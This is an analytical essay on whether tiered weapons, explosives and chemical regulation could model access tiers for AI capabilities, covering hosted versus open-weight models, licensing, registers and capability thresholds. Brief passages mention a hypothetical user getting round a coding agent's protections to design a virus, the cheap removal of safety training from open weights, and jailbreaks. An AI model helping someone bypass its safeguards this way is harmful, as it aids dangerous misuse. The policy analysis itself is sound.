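# Tiered Weapons Regulation as a Model for Access to AI Capabilities

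## What is being compared

Tiered weapons regulation sorts weapons into classes and sets different conditions for having each. A class together with its conditions is an access tier. In its simplest form, the model has three tiers. The lowest covers ordinary rifles and shotguns, which most adults may own. The middle tier, which in US law includes machine guns and grenades, is open only to people who go through extra vetting and accept an official record tying the weapon to them. The top tier covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which no private person may have. This general structure is common, but countries draw the line between the first two tiers in very different places. Most Americans can buy a pistol that nearly everyone in Britain is barred from owning.

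In March 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith published *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* on the blog Noahpinion. A dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, prompted the essay. Smith thinks the situation changed when AI agents became reliable, because an agent carries out long tasks with little supervision and might do harm itself, while a chatbot could teach someone to do harm or talk them into it. He imagines a teenager who gets round the protections on a coding agent and has it design a lethal virus, find a laboratory to make it and mail him a sample. The only barriers in this scenario are the ones AI companies chose to build, with no licensing, monitoring or central control. Smith suspects AI isn't regulated like a weapon because nobody has used an agent this way yet, much as few people saw airliners as weapons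 before September 2001.

His examples run from the gun to the tank to the nuclear bomb, and he puts a tank with a working main gun among the things a citizen cannot own. Federal law instead treats a large-bore gun as a "destructive device", which belongs to the controlled middle tier. The error matters a little because the middle tier is the most useful part of the model for AI. Few people want either to ban the technology outright or to give everyone every capability.

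Smith also raises cars as an objection. A driver can kill a crowd, yet the public may own cars because controlling them like guns would wreck the economy, and AI agents promise economic gains too. But states license drivers and register vehicles, so cars look more like a middle tier with a very low bar than an exception to graded access. States also grade access to explosives and laboratory pathogens, whose ordinary uses are peaceful. The comparison therefore doesn't require AI to be a weapon, but whether the regulatory structure would work for AI still needs to be settled.

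### What a tier attaches to

*AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026) grants that AI is risky, like electricity and aviation, but argues that the harder question is where the risk attaches and whether a proposed rule targets that point. Weapons law offers at least four such points.

A rule can depend on the item or on the person who holds it. US law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically by a single function of the trigger, so an examiner can classify a gun without knowing anything about its owner. A felony conviction, by contrast, makes someone a prohibited person, who may be committing a crime by having a hunting rifle that a neighbor could lawfully own.

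Purpose is a third point of comparison. The Chemical Weapons Convention counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder has it for a permitted purpose and in an amount that fits that purpose, a rule known as the general-purpose criterion. Chlorine is therefore allowed for treating water but counts as a weapon if it is meant for an artillery shell. Because the amount must also fit the purpose, a laboratory that tests protective masks might justify a few grams of nerve agent but would struggle to justify a drum of it.

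Working regimes combine these. A licence gives a vetted person or organisation permission, and often limits what they may have and why. Registration links one item to one holder, which helps the police when the item turns up somewhere else. Purpose is the hardest of the four to check because it depends on someone's intentions. Regulators usually judge it from the holder or the quantity, for example by checking whether a buyer is a real waterworks or whether a waterworks needs that much.

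### How people get AI

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, puts the cost of training leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it to behave differently.

The same report lays out seven levels of access, from a model that outsiders cannot use, through chatbot apps and programming interfaces, to full publication of weights, data and code. For a regulator, the step from hosted to open-weight models matters far more than the others. A hosted model runs on computers that the company controls, so users can send requests and get answers, but the weights never leave. An open-weight model is one whose developer has put the weights online for anyone to download. People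 often call such models open source, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object in *Beyond the Binary* that many of these releases leave out the training data or the full code, so the label overstates how much the developer has disclosed.

Companies use safeguards on hosted models, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving certain kinds of help. One common safeguard is a classifier, a separate AI system that detects certain kinds of requests so that the company can block or redirect them. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it set classifiers to redirect requests about cyberattacks, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older, weaker model. The company said it was worried about uplift, the help a model gives a malicious user beyond what a search engine or other source already offers. It also conceded that much advanced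 use is dual-use. A security professional trying to fix a flaw, for example, may ask exactly the same question as an attacker trying to exploit it. The practical reason for AI rules to consider who holds access and for what purpose is that a classifier given only the question cannot tell these two users apart.

Most of these safeguards run on the company's machines. Only the safety training comes with the downloaded weights, and whoever downloads them can undo it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. That model was far smaller than today's largest, so the cost does not carry over directly. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that serving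 and retraining the biggest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But they add that one copy with its safety training removed can circulate to many users who could not have made it themselves.

### Why a hosted service can be withdrawn and a download cannot

Events in June 2026 illustrate the hosted case. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for all customers. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that global access to Fable was back by 1 July. Anthropic could stop and later resume service because every request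 went through its computers.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a file down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated user can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Özcan and colleagues describe open-weight models as having "no undo button". Tse and colleagues call release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. A release also has immediate effects across borders, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of these models as a matter of shared international interest.

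Developers still have good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can inspect and test the model, a hospital can run it without sending patient data to another company, and people can adapt it to languages that large firms neglect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. A tiered system that banned every open-weight model would therefore be a poor one.

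Whether a model is hosted or downloaded also determines how many of the four points of attachment a regulator can use. With a hosted model, all four are available. The item can be the whole model or a single ability, such as finding software flaws. The holder can be an organisation that the company has vetted, and the purpose can be one that the organisation has declared. For example, Anthropic offers Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable with fewer safeguards, to organisations that apply for access for cybersecurity or biomedical research. Quantity can be controlled by limiting how many requests a customer may send.

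When users can download a model's weights, control over access can depend only on the item, which is the model itself. The developer decides once whether to publish it, and after that nobody checks who is using the weights or why. Limits on quantity mean very little for a file that people can copy at almost no cost. Developers can restrict the purposes of use in their release terms, but those restrictions depend on users' goodwill. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although Meta's terms expressly forbade it.

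### Limits on building and limits on using

A government could also aim its rules at an earlier stage and forbid anyone to create certain systems. Toh and Jain separate this neatly from the question of access. They define a Capability Boundary, the most capable and autonomous system that anyone should build or deploy, and an Accessibility Boundary, which says who may have a given capability below that ceiling and on what terms. In their notation a system's capability C must not exceed a maximum. Below the maximum, the breadth of access X, which runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone), must satisfy

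X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

where A is the system's autonomy, D is how serious the consequences are in the field where people use it, and S stands for its declared use and demonstrated safety. The permitted breadth B never rises as C, A or D goes up, never falls as demonstrated safety improves, and reaches zero at the capability ceiling. This is tidy, but it gives only a direction. Toh and Jain put no numbers on B and describe their curves as illustrative, so the formula says that access should narrow as danger grows without saying where any line falls.

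Companies already set limits on both release and development in their internal policies. Under the Meta framework summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model at the "high" risk level must not be released, and development must stop at the "critical" level. OpenAI's framework also halts further development at its "critical" level until specified safeguards are in place.

Smith's essay combines a worry about companies with a worry about customers. He argues that a state needs a monopoly on force, so it cannot let a private firm keep full control of something as powerful as a nuclear weapon. His example of the teenager with the virus concerns customers, and access tiers mainly address that second worry. A rule that keeps a model from the public doesn't restrict the developer, which still has the weights and can use the model internally with whatever safeguards it likes. Weapons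 law has less trouble here because it licenses manufacturers as well as owners. Most of the weapons comparison, however, concerns who may use what others have built, so a system of AI access tiers would need a separate rule to cover developers.

### What the comparison has to show

For the weapons model to apply to AI, a regulator needs a threshold it can measure. With a gun, it can measure the barrel and test whether the trigger mechanism fires repeatedly. An AI capability threshold is a level of measured or estimated ability at which stricter rules begin, and how to measure that ability is much less settled. Toh and Jain list three indicators, which are the computing power used in training, scores on standard tests, and evaluations that probe directly for dangerous abilities. They regard computing power as a coarse indicator whose meaning shifts over time, because developers learn to get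 more from the same amount. The direct evaluations cost more but track the danger better. It is not obvious that any of the three is reliable enough to justify a prison sentence.

Tiered regulation also needs a workable way to vet holders. The June directive was a rule about the holder, applying only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched the models off for everybody to comply. Anthropic put the number of people with access in the hundreds of millions, and nobody runs gun-style checks on that many people every time a new model appears. Vetting seems feasible for a small upper tier of security firms and laboratories but much less so for the general public, which suggests that the open tier has to be wide.

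A tiered system also needs someone with the authority to assign models and people to tiers, and the rest of society has to accept that authority as legitimate. Toh and Jain compare three candidates. Developers can sort their own models, which is quick but leaves no independent check. Legislatures can set thresholds by statute, which carries more authority but is slower. Independent evaluation bodies could certify each assignment, which is the option Toh and Jain prefer. Even a company subject to government restrictions may accept the principle behind them. In its June statement, Anthropic agreed that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but objected that this order came without a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

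Finally, the restricted tier must not leak much. Users can find a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a hosted model's safeguards. Thieves can copy the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case as of December 2025. The tier can also fail without a breach if another developer publishes an equally capable model, and the report estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Toh and Jain accept that some weights will leak and some developers will publish, and claim only that tiers make such proliferation rarer and more expensive. That standard is fair, since states keep weapons tiers even though those leak too. But a stolen machine gun arms only one person at a time, whereas stolen weights arm everyone who has a copy and the computers to run it, so a rate of loss that police can tolerate for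 machine guns could be far too high for AI.

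## How firearms are sorted into tiers

Two federal laws sort civilian guns in the United States. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers ordinary rifles, shotguns and handguns, and the National Firearms Act of 1934 adds stricter rules for a short list of weapons that Congress thought more dangerous. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), part of the Justice Department, enforces both. The federal rules are a minimum. States can add their own restrictions, and some add a great many.

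### Ordinary guns

The Gun Control Act controls access to guns mainly through sellers. Anyone in the business of selling guns needs a federal licence. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2020), a licensed dealer may not sell a rifle or shotgun to anyone under 18 or a handgun to anyone under 21, and must record each buyer's name, age and address. The buyer needs no federal licence, and the federal government keeps no register of ordinary guns.

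The statute lists nine groups of prohibited persons, including fugitives, unlawful drug users, people under certain restraining orders and people with a misdemeanor conviction for domestic violence. The best-known group is people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, regardless of the sentence they received. Prohibited status can be reversed. Diaz (2026) reported in *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* that the Justice Department had just published a final rule to restore gun rights to people with felony convictions, with exceptions that include violent offenses.

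Before handing over a gun in this tier, the dealer checks the buyer's photo identification and contacts the National Instant Criminal Background Check System. The system may clear or refuse the sale, and if three business days pass without a refusal, the dealer may go ahead. After clearing a sale, the system's operators must destroy their records of the buyer and the transfer, and may keep only an identifying number and a date.

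The check also has a large gap, because only licensees have to run it, and the definition of a dealer in the U.S. Code's *Firearms* (2021) leaves out people who make occasional sales or sell off a personal collection. A man selling his own shotgun to a neighbor doesn't have to run a check unless his state requires it. He commits a crime if he has reasonable cause to believe that the neighbor is a prohibited person, but federal law doesn't require him to find out. A company that hosts an AI model is in a position like the dealer's, while someone who passes on a downloaded copy is closer to the private seller.

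### The 1934 list

The National Firearms Act is formally a tax law. Its title in the U.S. Statutes at Large (1934) describes an act to tax makers, importers and dealers in "certain firearms and machine guns". According to ATF's *National Firearms Act* page, Congress passed it to curtail, and if possible stop, trade in weapons that it associated with gangland crimes such as the St. Valentine's Day Massacre, rather than to raise revenue. Attorney General Homer Cummings conceded that an outright ban would be unconstitutional and urged a 100 percent tax on machine guns instead, according to Gun Digest's *National Firearms Act*. Congress settled on $200 per transfer, which was about the price of a machine gun and is roughly $5,000 today, adjusted for consumer prices.

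The original bill for the National Firearms Act, H.R. 9066, covered handguns as well as machine guns, silencers and sawed-off long guns, according to We Like Shooting's *The National Firearms Act of 1934*, an account by a pro-gun website hostile to the law. Congress dropped handguns before passing the act. According to the Senate report on the act, a citizen might keep a pistol or revolver for protection, but there was no reason for anyone except a law officer to have a machine gun.

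The classes that remain are these, with the definitions from the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code*:

| Class | What puts a weapon in it | Can a civilian register a new one? | Federal transfer tax in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine gun | Fires more than one shot automatically by a single function of the trigger | No | $200 |
| Destructive device | Bomb, grenade, mine or similar item, or a bore above half an inch, with exceptions | Yes | $200 |
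| Short-barreled rifle | Barrel under 16 inches, or a cut-down rifle under 26 inches overall | Yes | $0 |
| Short-barreled shotgun | Barrel under 18 inches, or a cut-down shotgun under 26 inches overall | Yes | $0 |
| Silencer | Muffles the sound of a shot | Yes | $0 |
| "Any other weapon" | Concealable oddities, such as pen guns and smooth-bore pistols for shotgun shells | Yes | $0 |

Dropping handguns from the act left its tiers inconsistent. A rifle with a 15-inch barrel must be federally registered, while a pistol with a four-inch barrel, which is much easier to hide, stays in the ordinary tier because the statute expressly excludes pistols with rifled barrels. The usual explanation is that the drafters restricted short-barreled long guns to stop people from sawing down longer ones to get around the handgun rules, and then kept that restriction when the handgun rules were dropped. *The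 Power to Tax* (2025), a law article on how Congress chose what to include, argues for removing short-barreled rifles and silencers from the act. In 1934 the barrel limit was 18 inches for both rifles and shotguns, but the rifle limit is now 16. A length limit has the real advantage of being easy to apply, but that has also let this one outlast much of its purpose.

### Approval and the register

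A person needs permission before making or acquiring a weapon on the list. ATF's rule in the Federal Register (2026) sets out the two main routes. Someone who wants to make one, for example by shortening a rifle, files a Form 1 and waits for approval before starting. Someone who wants to transfer an existing one files a Form 4 and can't hand it over until ATF approves that particular recipient. The process normally involves fingerprints and photographs. The three-day rule has no equivalent here, so a transfer can't go ahead if ATF doesn't answer.

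Approval registers the weapon to its new holder in the National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record. Each entry lists the weapon's make, model, serial number, registration date and transaction history, along with the holder's name and address, according to *The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives' National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record*, a review by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. The government keeps this record permanently, whereas in the ordinary tier it must delete its record of a lawful buyer. The holder must keep proof of registration and show it on request.

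As first written, the act required people who already had unregistered weapons to register them, and the Treasury could pass what they disclosed to state police, who could prosecute. Registering could therefore amount to a confession, a problem that would matter for any new register. In 1968 the Supreme Court held in *Haynes* that a person charged with having an unregistered weapon could plead the privilege against self-incrimination, which, in ATF's account, made the law "virtually unenforceable". Congress amended the act the same year to bar prosecutors from using registration papers as evidence of earlier or simultaneous offenses and to remove the duty on existing holders to register.

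It also allowed existing weapons to be registered only during a 30-day amnesty. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the amnesty ended on 1 December 1968, after which an unregistered weapon became contraband that nobody could register. A family that finds a grandfather's unregistered war-trophy machine gun in the attic today has no lawful way to keep it. A rule requiring people to declare AI models they had already downloaded could also run into the *Haynes* problem if having the models were already an offense.

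The tax lost most of its deterrent effect because Congress never raised it from $200 to keep up with inflation. ATF processed 41,579 forms under the act in fiscal 2005 and 1,507,443 in fiscal 2025, according to its *Data & Statistics* page. Some of those are paperwork between businesses, but applications to make or transfer silencers, short-barreled guns and "any other weapons" alone came to 810,099 in 2025. A 2025 statute cut the tax on those classes to zero from January 2026. The application and registration rules stayed in place, although in August 2026 a federal judge in Texas lifted them for the plaintiffs in one case. *$0 Tax Left NFA with No Constitutional Basis* (Halbrook, 2026) explains that the ruling rests on the missing tax.

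Those figures suggest that individual approval can extend to many more people than a handful of specialists, though far fewer than the general public. An agency can handle about a million applications a year for a tier that Congress designed to be nearly empty.

### The 1986 freeze

Machine guns in America are partly licensed and partly banned for civilians, though people often describe them simply as licensed. Until 1986, a civilian could have a newly made machine gun registered by going through the approval process and paying the tax. Congress then added section 922(o) of title 18 to a bill that otherwise mostly loosened gun controls. The section makes it unlawful for any person to transfer or possess a machine gun, except for federal and state government bodies, including police departments, and for machine guns lawfully possessed before it took effect on 19 May 1986.

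The second exception created a closed stock of machine guns. The regulation in the eCFR, the online federal code, lets a holder keep or sell a gun registered before that date, subject to the usual approval. It directs ATF to refuse other applications to make, transfer or import one, apart from the government exceptions. A civilian with a clean record can't get a machine gun made in 2026 by passing a stricter check. Two identical guns from the same production line can be treated differently because only one was registered before the cutoff.

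ATF counted about 234,718 machine guns transferable to private individuals in June 2025, roughly a tenth of the 2.38 million on the register. The rest include guns registered to government agencies, dealers' samples for sales to police, exported guns and war trophies that no longer fire. Some of the transferable guns may be broken or abroad, so even the smaller figure is uncertain. Folloder, writing in a trade magazine in 2016, reported an ATF count of 175,977 for February of that year. The stock is frozen, so most of the difference of nearly 59,000 must come from how ATF counted. ATF says the register can match a serial number to a person but was never built for searches by category. A register therefore may not give regulators a reliable count of what it covers.

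Registered machine guns cost far more than similar semi-automatic rifles. A Colt M16A1, the automatic rifle that American soldiers carried in Vietnam, sold for $38,400 at Morphy Auctions' *December 16, 17, & 18, 2025 Firearms & Militaria* (2025). In April 2026 the eight most expensive machine guns on GunBroker (2026), an online marketplace, sold for between $28,025 and $81,025, and a registered M16A1 receiver, the part that legally counts as the gun, sold there for $25,325. A new semi-automatic AR-15, which looks much the same and fires the same cartridge, often costs around $1,000. An ATF agent told Fortune (2018) that the supply is fixed and demand has pushed up the value.

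So the freeze rations machine guns by price. The $200 tax once doubled the price of a machine gun but now adds about half a percent to the price of that M16A1. Any safety the tier provides today comes partly from vetting and partly from price, since few criminals would spend $30,000 on a traceable weapon. The freeze also keeps machine guns rare, which helps the government defend its restrictions under the Supreme Court's "common use" test for which arms the Constitution protects.

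Section 922(o) closes the register to new civilian machine guns but doesn't mention destructive devices, so a civilian can still apply to make or register a new one, with a $200 tax on each. Each live grenade counts as a destructive device, as does a cannon with a bore above half an inch, unless an exception applies. In 2006 destructive devices made up 62.2 percent of the weapons on the register, against 20.5 percent for machine guns. A dealer needs specific authorization to sell one to an ordinary customer, and the separate rules on explosives apply to anything that blows up. Still, Congress froze the class it happened to be voting on, so the register is closed to a new submachine gun but open to a new grenade, and the tiers don't strictly follow how many people a weapon can kill.

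### When the line is a mechanical feature

The test for a machine gun, whether it fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger", dates from 1934. Congress has since widened the definition, notably in 1968, but it still depends on that test. The definition now also covers a weapon that can readily be restored to automatic fire, the frame or receiver alone, any part intended solely for converting another gun into a machine gun, and a set of parts under one person's control that could be assembled into one. Small conversion devices therefore count as machine guns even when they are not installed in a gun.

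In an ordinary semi-automatic rifle, pulling the trigger releases a spring-loaded hammer, which strikes the firing pin. The gun then ejects the spent case, loads a new cartridge and pushes the hammer back, where a catch holds it until the shooter eases off the trigger and pulls again. The automatic version has an extra part that releases the hammer each time a new cartridge is ready, for as long as the shooter holds the trigger down.

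A bump stock gets close to the same result without that part. It replaces the piece of the rifle that rests against the shoulder with a casing in which the rest of the gun slides. Recoil throws the gun backward, away from the shooter's finger, and the trigger resets. The shooter's other hand keeps pushing the gun forward, so the trigger bumps into the finger and the gun fires again. In October 2017, a gunman using bump stocks killed 58 people and wounded more than 500 within minutes at a concert in Las Vegas.

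ATF had decided on more than ten occasions that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. It reversed itself after the Las Vegas shooting, and its 2018 rule gave owners 90 days to destroy the devices or hand them in. Michael Cargill surrendered two and sued. In *Garland v. Cargill*, the Supreme Court (2024) ruled for him 6–3. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, read "function of the trigger" as the trigger's mechanical movement. He reasoned that each shot is a separate function because the trigger must reset between shots, even with a bump stock. He added that the firing wasn't automatic either, since the shooter must keep pushing forward with the other hand.

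Justice Sotomayor's dissent focused on what the shooter does. One pull begins the sequence, and after that he only has to hold steady pressure, much as he would on a true machine gun. She wrote that an ordinary person with an AR-15 can fire about 60 rounds a minute and a professional sport shooter up to 180. A bump stock allows 400 to 800, which overlaps with a military M16's 700 to 950. In her view, the majority had given manufacturers a way around the law.

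Both sides largely agreed about the danger. Justice Alito joined the majority but accepted that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. He thought the simple remedy was for Congress to amend the definition. Justice Thomas observed that Congress could have based the definition on rate of fire but chose not to, and that a law isn't useless just because it covers less than its purpose might suggest.

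Drawing the line by danger would be difficult because a rate of fire depends on the shooter as well as the gun. Thomas pointed out that a skilled shooter can bump-fire an unmodified rifle, and Sotomayor described people doing it with a belt loop or a rubber band, though less accurately. A limit of 300 rounds a minute might cover millions of ordinary rifles unless it specified who was shooting. The mechanical test avoids that problem, but it gives people a reason to design products that fall just outside it. An AI rule based on a convenient proxy, such as the computing power used in training, would create the same incentive.

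Another product, the forced-reset trigger, was already on sale. Its mechanism pushes the trigger forward after each shot, so a shooter who keeps pulling fires again very quickly. ATF had classified these triggers as machine guns too. In July 2024 a federal court in Texas applied *Cargill* and held that they were not, and in May 2025 the government settled with the manufacturer, Rare Breed Triggers. According to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Announces Settlement of Litigation Between the Federal Government and Rare Breed Triggers* (2025), the company agreed not to develop the triggers for pistols and to enforce its patents against infringers who might threaten public safety. The Associated Press' *Justice Department deal ends a ban on an aftermarket trigger* (2025) called the deal a dramatic shift in policy.

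The government agreed to return triggers it had seized and not to enforce section 922(o) against people who have or transfer triggers covered by the settlement. ATF's *Rare Breed Triggers' FRT-15s and Wide-Open Triggers (WOTs) Return* notice adds that state bans still apply and that prohibited persons can't have theirs back. Congress did not change the statute. One court's reading of it and the settlement moved the device from the most restricted civilian class to the least restricted. The device is kept out of pistols partly by a promise from its manufacturer.

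### Britain and the European Union

Britain uses similar tiers but starts from the opposite presumption. Under the Firearms Act 1968, a person who wants a rifle must apply to the police for a firearm certificate and show a "good reason" for having it, such as deer stalking on land where he has permission to shoot, or membership of a target club. The police must also be satisfied that he is fit to have a gun and that public safety won't suffer. The certificate lists the particular guns and limits the ammunition. Shotguns have long had a separate certificate with an easier test. Machine guns, most self-loading rifles and nearly all handguns are in a prohibited class that requires authority from ministers, which ordinary shooters don't get. Parliament added the rifles to this class after a mass shooting at Hungerford in 1987 and the handguns after the one at Dunblane in 1996.

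American dealers don't have to ask a customer what a hunting rifle is for. The British test requires the applicant to name a purpose, which the police can check with a landowner or a club secretary.

The European Union sets common minimum rules through its firearms directive, Directive 2021/555, and member states may adopt stricter ones. Category A covers prohibited weapons, including automatic firearms, with narrow exceptions for holders such as museums and certain collectors. Category B includes most handguns, and owners need individual authorization. Category C includes many bolt-action hunting rifles, which owners must declare to the authorities. A semi-automatic centerfire rifle moves into category A when someone inserts a magazine that holds more than ten rounds, so a small part can determine a gun's tier.

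### One buyer, three guns

Suppose a 40-year-old in Texas with no criminal record wants a bolt-action rifle to hunt deer. He goes to a licensed dealer, shows his driver's license, fills in a form and waits while the dealer contacts the background check system. He will probably take the rifle home the same day. If he buys it from a neighbor, federal law requires no check.

Next he wants a machine gun made in 1985. He has to find an owner willing to sell one that was on the register before 19 May 1986, and he can expect to pay about the price of a new car. If the seller lives in another state, the gun normally goes first to a specially licensed dealer in Texas. ATF then receives a Form 4 with his fingerprints, photograph and the $200 tax, and the dealer keeps the gun until ATF approves the transfer. After that, the register lists his name beside the serial number. He needs federal permission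 to take the gun across a state line, and if he sells it, the next buyer goes through the same process.

Finally, he asks for the same model, made in 2026. ATF will refuse the application regardless of his record or how much he offers to pay. He could become a licensed manufacturer or dealer, pay the special occupational tax and hold new machine guns as samples for sale to police departments, but he could not sell one to himself as a private citizen.

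## How explosives, chemicals and pathogens are controlled

Regulators grade access to explosives, chemicals and pathogens by type, by strength or amount, and by intended use. Congress could not close these materials to new civilian buyers as it did machine guns, because very few people need a machine gun for their work, while quarries, factories and vaccine laboratories depend on dynamite, industrial acids and live bacteria. These materials are a closer parallel to AI than machine guns are, since most people who ask a model about chemistry or computer security also have an ordinary reason.

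### Explosives in the United States

The main federal explosives law dates from 1970. Its stated purpose, in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, is to reduce the hazard from misused and badly stored explosives without unnecessarily burdening mining, farming and other lawful uses. For three decades, people could buy explosives within their own state without a federal permit. Since the Safe Explosives Act of 2002, anyone who receives explosives has needed a federal licence or permit unless the material is exempt.

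ATF issues three grades of permission for explosives. A business that imports, makes or sells them needs a licence, which costs $200 and lasts three years. Someone who only uses explosives can get a three-year user permit for $100 and buy from suppliers in any state. A limited permit costs $25, lasts 12 months and allows six deliveries, all from suppliers in the holder's own state. It suits a farmer who blasts tree stumps a few times a year. *18 USC 843*, as reproduced by OpenJurist, caps the fee for a limited permit at $50. In 1934, by contrast, Congress set the machine gun tax high enough to deter buyers.

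The farmer still goes through much the same vetting as a mining company. The Federal Register's *Implementation of the Safe Explosives Act* (2003) lists the requirements that the 2002 act added. Applicants supply fingerprints and photographs of the "responsible persons" in charge, and ATF runs background checks on them and on every employee who will have access to explosives. Inspectors may visit a limited permit holder's storage without a warrant. Explosives law therefore vets an organisation by vetting the people inside it, whereas a gun dealer only has to check a single buyer. An AI company that opens a restricted model to a firm with a thousand employees also faces the problem of vetting an organisation.

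The list of prohibited persons for explosives only partly overlaps with the one for guns. Explosives law excludes most foreigners who are not permanent residents. It doesn't mention people with misdemeanor domestic violence convictions or people under restraining orders, both of whom federal law bars from having guns. Someone in either group could therefore be barred from owning a rifle but still be eligible for an explosives permit. This is probably because the laws were drafted separately, rather than because of a judgment about danger.

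Explosives also come with duties that continue after the sale. The seller must record the buyer's identity and also a statement of intended use, which no federal law requires for a hunting rifle. The holder must keep the material in approved storage, under rules that vary with its class, type and quantity, and report a theft or loss within 24 hours of discovering it. Makers of plastic explosives must add a detection agent. Congress imposed that rule in 1996, after terrorists used plastic explosives to destroy two airliners in 1988 and 1989. Most private holders of stock without the agent had three years to use it up, whereas owners of registered machine guns could keep theirs indefinitely.

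Some materials are exempt from these controls. The U.S. Code requires no federal explosives permit for small arms ammunition, or for up to 50 pounds of commercially made black powder intended solely for sporting, recreational or cultural use in antique guns and similar devices. Congress raised the black powder limit from five pounds to 50 in 1975. The exemption depends on both purpose and quantity, but federal law sets up no permit check on the purpose, and a shop has little way to tell whether a buyer who claims to shoot antique rifles is lying. Congress in effect accepted a known risk to accommodate hobbyists.

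Section 842(p) covers knowledge instead of materials. It criminalizes teaching someone how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about it, but only if the teacher intends to further a federal crime of violence or knows that the particular person he is teaching intends such a crime. A chemistry textbook is therefore legal, and a company whose chatbot gave the same explanation to a million users would probably be outside the section too, because it doesn't intend a crime and rarely knows what any one user is planning.

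### Explosives precursors in the European Union

Permits for dynamite do little to prevent homemade bombs, because shops sell some of the ingredients for cleaning, gardening and hobbies. A European Commission report lists terrorist attacks with homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Britain in 2017 (two attacks) and Lyon in 2019. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) covers precursors, the chemicals from which people can make explosives. It replaced a weaker 2013 regulation and has applied since February 2021.

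As adopted, the regulation restricts nine substances above set concentrations. Hydrogen peroxide falls into three tiers. Anyone may buy it at up to 12 percent by weight. Between 12 and 35 percent, a private buyer needs a licence, and each member state decides whether to offer one. Above 35 percent, no private buyer may have it. Private buyers can also be licensed to buy three other substances above their basic limits, but the regulation allows no such licences for the remaining five.

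The drafters considered the threat each substance posed and the volume traded. They also looked for a concentration at which the product would still do its ordinary job but be much less useful to a bomb-maker. This is a clever way to grade a dual-use product because most customers lose nothing. AI companies attempt something similar when they send risky requests to a weaker model, although a model's ability is far harder to measure than a chemical's concentration.

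Before granting a licence, the authority considers the applicant's need for the substance, criminal record and storage plans, and whether a weaker product would do. It must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to doubt that the use is legitimate. A licence lasts at most three years. At each sale, the shop checks the buyer's identity and writes the amount on the licence. Without this record, someone could build up a stockpile unnoticed by staying within the limit on every purchase.

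Professionals don't need a licence. A farmer or a cleaning company has to show identification, state its trade and say what it will use the substance for, and the seller must judge whether that use fits the trade. The seller keeps the information for 18 months and can rely on one check for a year, unless the customer's purchases change significantly. Shop staff therefore do much of the vetting, which keeps costs low but makes the quality of the checks depend on their judgment. A false declaration backed by a real company's details might well get through.

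For nine more substances, including acetone, the regulation doesn't restrict buyers but requires sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The same duty covers the restricted substances. Warning signs include a customer who can't plausibly explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity or combination, refuses to show identification or insists on paying a large sum in cash. The rule doesn't affect a nail salon that orders its usual amount of acetone. Online marketplaces must also look for suspicious sales, but under the regulation they have no general duty to monitor their users.

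The regulation can also be updated when criminals switch ingredients. The Commission can change the concentration limits, or add a substance to the reporting list, without a full new law, and an urgent change can take effect immediately. A member state that finds a new threat can restrict the substance involved on its own territory while the Commission considers whether to act for the whole Union. Adding a substance to the restricted list for every member state takes longer, because the Commission's delegated powers don't cover it. An AI regulator would need the power to make quick changes even more, because AI capabilities change faster than bomb recipes.

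It is hard to say how many attacks the system has prevented. Member states send the European Commission yearly counts of suspicious transactions, thefts, inspections and licence applications, but these measure the system's activity rather than its effect on attacks. The Commission said in its February 2026 counter-terrorism agenda that it was reviewing the regulation because terrorists remained interested in homemade explosives. According to Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian page that tracks the revision, the new rules may also cover other high-risk chemicals that people could use in attacks.

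### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The European lists leave out any chemical that their drafters didn't think to include. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now binds 193 states, avoids this weakness by regulating chemicals according to their purpose. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) publishes the treaty's text and carries out its inspections. Article II applies the general-purpose criterion to every toxic chemical and precursor, so both the type and the amount must fit a permitted purpose.

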